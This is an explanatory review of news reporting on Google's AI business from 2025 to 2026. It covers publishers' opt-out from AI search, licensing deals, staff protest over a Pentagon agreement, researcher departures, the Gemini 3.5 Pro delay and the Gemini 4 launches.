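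### The opt-out of 2026

Google now offers much of what it had ruled out. In January 2026, the company said in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* that it was exploring an opt-out. On June 3, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) made an opt-out compulsory. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) obliges Google to give publishers effective controls over the use of their content in generative AI, credit them clearly and show them how users engage with their content in AI features. The CMA called it a "world-first requirement", according to The Next Web's *UK forces Google to let publishers opt out of AI search results*.

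On the same day, Google began testing a switch in Search Console, its free tool for website owners, that keeps a site from appearing in AI answers or being used to ground them. Google promised not to lower a site's ranking in ordinary results for using the switch. It made the switch available worldwide on August 31, Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out*. A single switch covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI summaries in Discover, Google's news feed. Google is due to add controls for individual pages by March 3, 2027.

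Few publishers seemed eager to use the opt-out. Chris Dicker, whose company owns the site Trusted Reviews, said "everyone is holding off" until they knew how many visitors the AI features sent them. Southern (2026) pointed out in *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot* that Google has begun putting its Top Stories carousel inside AI Overviews, so sites that opt out may also lose their spot there. One site that opted out estimated that it had been getting 21% of its Google clicks from AI features, and saw a possible increase in clicks on its regular listings.

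Google released the missing click figures on December 1, two days before the CMA's deadline, and Merca2's *Google abre a los editores de todo el mundo los datos* (2026) reported that publishers everywhere would get them. Google said half of the sites that appear daily in its AI search features have a higher click-through rate there than in search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, checked several sites and found this untrue of most of them, though he warned that they were not a fair sample. The new reports count only visitors who arrive from AI answers, so they can't show how many would have come without those answers, which is what website owners wanted to know in 2025.

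### Chatbot ads, recipes and licensing

Love also reported on how Google might earn money if people moved to other companies' chatbots. *Google places ads inside chatbot conversations with AI startups* (2025), the Star's reprint of her spring story, reports that Google's AdSense network, which places ads on other companies' websites, had expanded into chatbot conversations after tests with small companies including iAsk and Liner. Unnamed people described the tests, and both start-ups declined to discuss their relationship with Google. A Google spokesperson confirmed that websites could use AdSense for Search in "conversational AI experiences", so the main finding does not depend on the anonymous sources.

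The business was unproven. Advertisers often pay by the click, and people using generative AI tend to click on fewer links. Liner's chief executive said its users were an exception because they came to do research. A year later Google was bringing ads into its own AI answers. *Google’s AI Shift Is Causing a Collective Freak-Out* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg opinion column, described new ads that could include a chat agent, so a customer might never visit the advertiser's website.

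In early July, Love and Alba reported a small victory for publishers when Google confirmed that it had ended its test of Recipe Quick View (The Star, *Google ends recipe pilot that left creators fearing web-traffic hit*, 2025). The feature opened a version of a food blogger's recipe inside the search results. Google paid the bloggers who took part, but Raptive said the payments were far below their lost advertising income and estimated that a full launch would halve traffic to food blogs. Google did not say that it ended the test because of the complaints, though one blogger took the decision as a sign that Google had listened.

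Derek Slater, a technology policy consultant, told the reporters that recipes are facts, which copyright does not protect, so Google could still learn from them and write its own. Google has since made links to recipe pages more prominent in AI Mode, most recently in a change reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Improves Links For Recipes, Again* (2026).

On July 22 Love and Hannah Miller reported that Google wanted to license content from news organizations for an AI project, starting with about 20 national outlets. The number came from one person at an outlet Google had approached. Google said it was exploring new kinds of partnerships but would not discuss specific plans, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google in Licensing Talks With News Groups, Following AI Rivals* (2025).

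In December 2025 Google announced a pilot program to test AI features in Google News, with The Washington Post among its first partners, according to Gehan's *Google Strikes Tough Negotiating Stance With Publishers on AI Licensing*. This appears to be the project Love and Miller had described, although it is unclear whether it reached 20 outlets. In February 2026 Google showed publishers a separate tool for summarizing news articles, which met a cool reception, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Pitches AI News Summary Tool to Skittish Media Outlets* (2026).

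The deals can also limit what publishers gained from the CMA. Tobitt (2026) reported in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* that publishers who sign Google's new agreements cannot opt out of AI indexing.

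## AI researchers, worker protest and Google DeepMind, September 2025 to 2026

In September 2025 Love profiled Ashish Vaswani, a former Google researcher who argues that large companies' methods may be preventing breakthroughs in AI. Vaswani and seven others wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. He now runs Essential AI, a start-up in San Francisco.

The transformer helps to explain the worry. Most earlier language software worked through a sentence one word at a time. A transformer processes all the words together and calculates how much each word should affect the interpretation of every other. Chips can do these calculations in parallel, so a company can improve a model by adding more chips and more text. AI companies have since put enormous sums into larger versions of the same design. A new idea may need years of work before it can compete, and a company racing to release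 its next model has little reason to wait. Vaswani warned in Telecomlive's *We would like to be DeepSeek in the West* that pressure to earn money from AI may lead companies to give long-term research a lower priority.

Google developed the transformer and AlphaFold before ChatGPT started the AI race, so they don't show that Google would give researchers the same freedom now. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for AlphaFold.

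Researchers with other ideas can also find money elsewhere. David Silver left DeepMind in 2026 and raised $1.1 billion in seed capital for a start-up, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat, two of Google's most senior engineers, left to start a research company with Google as a founding investor, as Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Vaswani also has a stake in the argument, because Essential AI competes with the large companies for researchers and investment. His claim is hard to test because nobody can count the discoveries that companies failed to make.

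### Military AI and the workers' lost leverage

After a leave that lasted until 2026, Love returned to the subject of worker protest, which she had covered in 2024 when Google fired 28 workers after a sit-in over an Israeli contract. In *Google Workers Find It's a Different Era for Activism*, Love (2026) reported on April 3 that employees who had once led the fight against military AI were now on the sidelines.

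The earlier fight was over Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's part in it, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed that promise from its public AI principles in February 2025.

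Employees tried again within weeks of Love's story. On April 27 Bloomberg reported that hundreds of AI researchers had signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to keep Google's AI out of classified military work (Bloomberg Law's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) gives the opening of the report). The letter referred to "ongoing negotiations" with the Defense Department. Google still signed the agreement, which allows the military to use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the armed forces.

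In the Fortune article *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) examined the agreement's terms. It states that Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Fortune that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the policy group LawAI, said Google would also have to remove technical safeguards that stopped the government from doing something lawful. Bullock thought OpenAI's contract gave a firmer guarantee on surveillance, but cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of it.

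By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatures, according to one DeepMind researcher. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that protest had become harder because layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining position and because Google, after 2018, had closed the internal social network and many of the mailing lists that employees used to organize. Google's competitors OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon responded by labeling it a "supply chain risk" and ordering the military to stop using its products. In 2026 Google could therefore point to a penalty for refusing, which it could not do in 2018.

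Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned in June after lobbying against the deal for months, including by trying to enlist Dean. In May a group of DeepMind staff in London began a campaign for union recognition. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily, offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service, and says it is negotiating in good faith.

Love was right that employees had lost influence, since a letter, resignations and a union campaign did not stop the agreement. Her story's description of them as on the sidelines now seems less accurate, because they organized again within the month and the union campaign could give them a formal role in negotiations, which the Maven protesters never had.

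### Coding tools and departing researchers

Google had begun 2026 in a strong position. Gemini 3, released in November 2025, outperformed its rivals and prompted OpenAI to declare a "code red" of its own. Anthropic and OpenAI then pulled ahead in tools that write software.

In April, Bloomberg reported that Google had spread Gemini's coding abilities across half a dozen products with different names, while some of its own engineers preferred Anthropic's Claude Code. The Star reprinted the story as *Google's internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding*. A Google spokesperson pointed to "tremendous adoption" of the company's internal tools, which it was bringing together under one of them, Antigravity. The reprint doesn't name a reporter, and neither do other sites' copies of Bloomberg's reports on the employees' letter, a hiring deal in May and the August change of leadership,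 so none of the four stories can be credited to Love.

In June, Google had a staffing problem as well as a coding problem. Noam Shazeer, a Gemini leader, moved to OpenAI, and Jumper moved to Anthropic. About a week later, Love reported that two more senior researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, were also going to Anthropic. Adler had played a key role in AI coding. Pritzel worked on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data.

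In a Bloomberg television interview posted on Dailymotion, Love said the departures involved "a small number of people", but that few researchers anywhere can make a real difference to these models. Google replied that it had plenty of other talent. Bloomberg had already reported in May that DeepMind would pay roughly $100 million to license the start-up Contextual AI's technology and hire more than 20 of its researchers (Bloomberg Law's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026)).

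Love also reported that, shortly before Shazeer announced he was leaving, Google had moved the computing power for one of his projects to a larger pre-training team in London. Shazeer also co-wrote the transformer paper, and the episode looks like an example of what worried Vaswani, with a large company favoring its main model over a prominent researcher's own project. But Love did not say what the project was. She said the move seemed to be an attempt to encourage collaboration and that she was "still piecing it together".

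### The Gemini 3.5 Pro delay

On May 19, Google said its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, would come out in June. On July 16, Love and Alba reported that it was months behind schedule, largely because Google was still trying to improve the model's coding. Ten current and former employees described their frustration, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Delays Gemini 3.5 Pro Over Coding Issues*. Reuters, summarizing the story, added that engineers, researchers and managers were worried about rival models that outperformed Gemini.

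In mid-July the model was only about two weeks past Google's public deadline, so "months" presumably referred to an internal schedule. Two of Reuters' own sources confirmed the delay and its cause in an August article, which The Business Times reprinted as *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026). They said Google had delayed the flagship by two months after internal tests showed it trailing rivals in areas such as coding.

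In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) counted three missed deadlines. One DeepMind engineer traced the trouble to the summer of 2025, when Google was focused on protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chatbots. If the engineer is right, the priorities Google set in response to ChatGPT helped cause it to fall behind in the competition that followed. Google's spokesperson told Fortune that the model was in testing and acknowledged that the company needed to improve in coding.

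Google did dispute another explanation for the delay, low morale. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) drew on conversations with half a dozen current and former DeepMind employees, some of whom blamed the Pentagon agreement for the low morale. Google denied that morale was holding back its models or that many people had left over the agreement. It said it had lost a smaller share of its AI staff in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90% of people offered AI jobs accepted them, according to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *谷歌旗舰大模型难产背后* (2026). These figures are evidence against a mass exodus, but they are a poor measure of the loss of a few leading researchers, because an attrition rate counts every employee equally.

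### What Alphabet is spending

Love's coverage of Alphabet's results in July showed how much the company is spending on AI. Capital expenditure was $44.92 billion in the second quarter, mostly for data centers and the chips inside them. Alphabet pays for these assets at once but records the cost as depreciation over several years, so its profits can look healthy while cash runs short. This happened in the second quarter, when free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital expenditure, turned negative.

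Alphabet also forecast capital expenditure of $195 billion to $205 billion for 2026. The other three quarters would have to average $50 billion to $53 billion each to reach that total, so second-quarter spending was below the planned pace for the year. Even the low end of the forecast is more than twice Alphabet's revenue in 2016, the year Love had examined for Reuters when she asked whether the company could afford its experiments.

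The third figure was Google Cloud's $514 billion backlog, the value of signed contracts for services it has not yet delivered. The backlog is the best evidence that customers want what Alphabet is building, and cloud revenue had grown 82% in a year. But Alphabet will receive the money over several years and only as it provides the services, which requires more data centers. The backlog measures future sales, not profit, so it can't show whether the spending will be profitable.

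The shortage of computing power also affected which models Google released. While its flagship was late, the company released a series of Flash models, which are smaller and cheaper to run. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) noted that this made commercial sense. Developers' use of Google's models had risen in one quarter from 16 billion to 22 billion tokens (fragments of words) a minute, and Google said its computing supply remained tight.

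### The August change of leadership

On August 5, Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over Gemini, AI research and the Gemini app, and now reports directly to Pichai. Hassabis told staff he wanted time to "focus on the big picture".

Bloomberg, Reuters and Fortune all described more than a personal decision, but they emphasized different parts of it. Bloomberg focused on geography. Google had merged DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023, but their researchers had stayed on separate continents, which slowed decisions and frustrated people in both places. Kavukcuoglu and Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads an important coding effort, had now moved from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California.

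Reuters interviewed seven people who knew about Gemini's development and presented the change as part of a push to catch up. One described an April meeting at which Sergey Brin urged hundreds of DeepMind staff to move faster. Two said Google was moving some teams out of DeepMind. Fortune spoke to three current employees and one former employee, and its account is the most critical of Hassabis. One engineer, who had long been working 60-hour weeks, could not recall ever seeing him walk around the Gemini team's part of the office.

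Google rejected much of this. Its spokesperson denied that power was shifting to California and said that DeepMind would keep its autonomy in research. The spokesperson also said that Hassabis was often in the London office and that he and much of the leadership would stay in London.

Google's announcement supports part of the outside reporting. Nobody replaced Hassabis as chief executive of the laboratory, and the person who now controls Gemini works at headquarters and reports to Google's chief executive. Hassabis wrote that Kavukcuoglu and other leaders had been in charge of Gemini "for a while", so the announcement partly formalized a transfer that had already happened. It is less clear how much independence DeepMind's researchers have lost, because that evidence comes from a few unnamed employees.

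### Gemini 4

Google never released Gemini 3.5 Pro and went straight to Gemini 4. On September 30, it gave the first version, Argon, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. The same day, Love and Alba reported that some employees doubted how good the model was. The Serbian version of the story, *Google se suočava sa skepticizmom zaposlenih zbog novog Geminija 4* (2026), carries their byline.

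Google had announced leading scores on several benchmarks, including a security test on which Argon beat OpenAI's Astra. People with direct knowledge told the reporters that the model did less well when employees used it for real work, particularly some kinds of programming. One person singled out front-end design, which covers what users see in a website or app. Two others suspected "benchmaxxing", tuning a model to score well on tests at the expense of usefulness. *追求“跑分”但“实测”平平，谷歌“新旗舰”Gemini 4被内部员工质疑*, a Chinese account of the story by 鲍, is the source of these details. It also reports that Google had dropped 3.5 Pro because it missed internal targets.

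Some of the employees thought that even at its best, Gemini 4 would trail Anthropic's and OpenAI's top models in certain areas, while others thought Google had caught up. One person familiar with the model's development said people inside the company broadly agreed that Gemini 4 was at the frontier, and denied that it struggled with messy, real programming tasks.

Google called the claims of poor performance inaccurate. It referred Bloomberg to Kavukcuoglu's remarks at a conference the week before, which expressed confidence in the team, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌发布旗舰AI模型Gemini 4 Argon 内部质疑编程实战表现* (2026). That was a weak answer to specific complaints about coding. Tulsee Doshi, who heads Gemini products, gave Axios a better one, saying that many employees were relying on Argon "for their hardest coding and research problems", according to Mills's *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (2026).

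Both accounts could be true, since a model can be excellent at some programming tasks and poor at others. Love and Alba's sources gave no failure rate or side-by-side test to show how common the problems were. In *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'*, Schoon (2026) reported the same dispute and Google's defense of the model.

The summer's reports of delay at Google are out of date. Argon became generally available two weeks after its limited release, and Google released three more Gemini 4 models in November.

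| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Google releases Gemini 3 |
| May 19, 2026 | Google promises Gemini 3.5 Pro for June |
| July 16, 2026 | Love and Alba report that 3.5 Pro is months late |
| September 30, 2026 | Google gives Gemini 4 Argon to selected cybersecurity partners |
| October 13, 2026 | Google opens Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers |
| November 10, 2026 | Google releases Gemini 4 Carbon |
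| November 18, 2026 | Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon |

The October and November dates come from three Google announcements by Kavukcuoglu (2026): *Gemini 4 Argon*, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*. The third November model was Gemini 4 Hydrogen, according to EconoTimes' *Google introduces three Gemini 4 models in November AI update* (2026).

Neon is relevant to another concern in Love and Alba's story, the cost of running Gemini 4. One of their sources had said the model was very large, and large models usually cost more to run, which would reduce Alphabet's profit margins as its capital expenditure rose. Google presents Neon as a cheaper model for complex coding and analysis.
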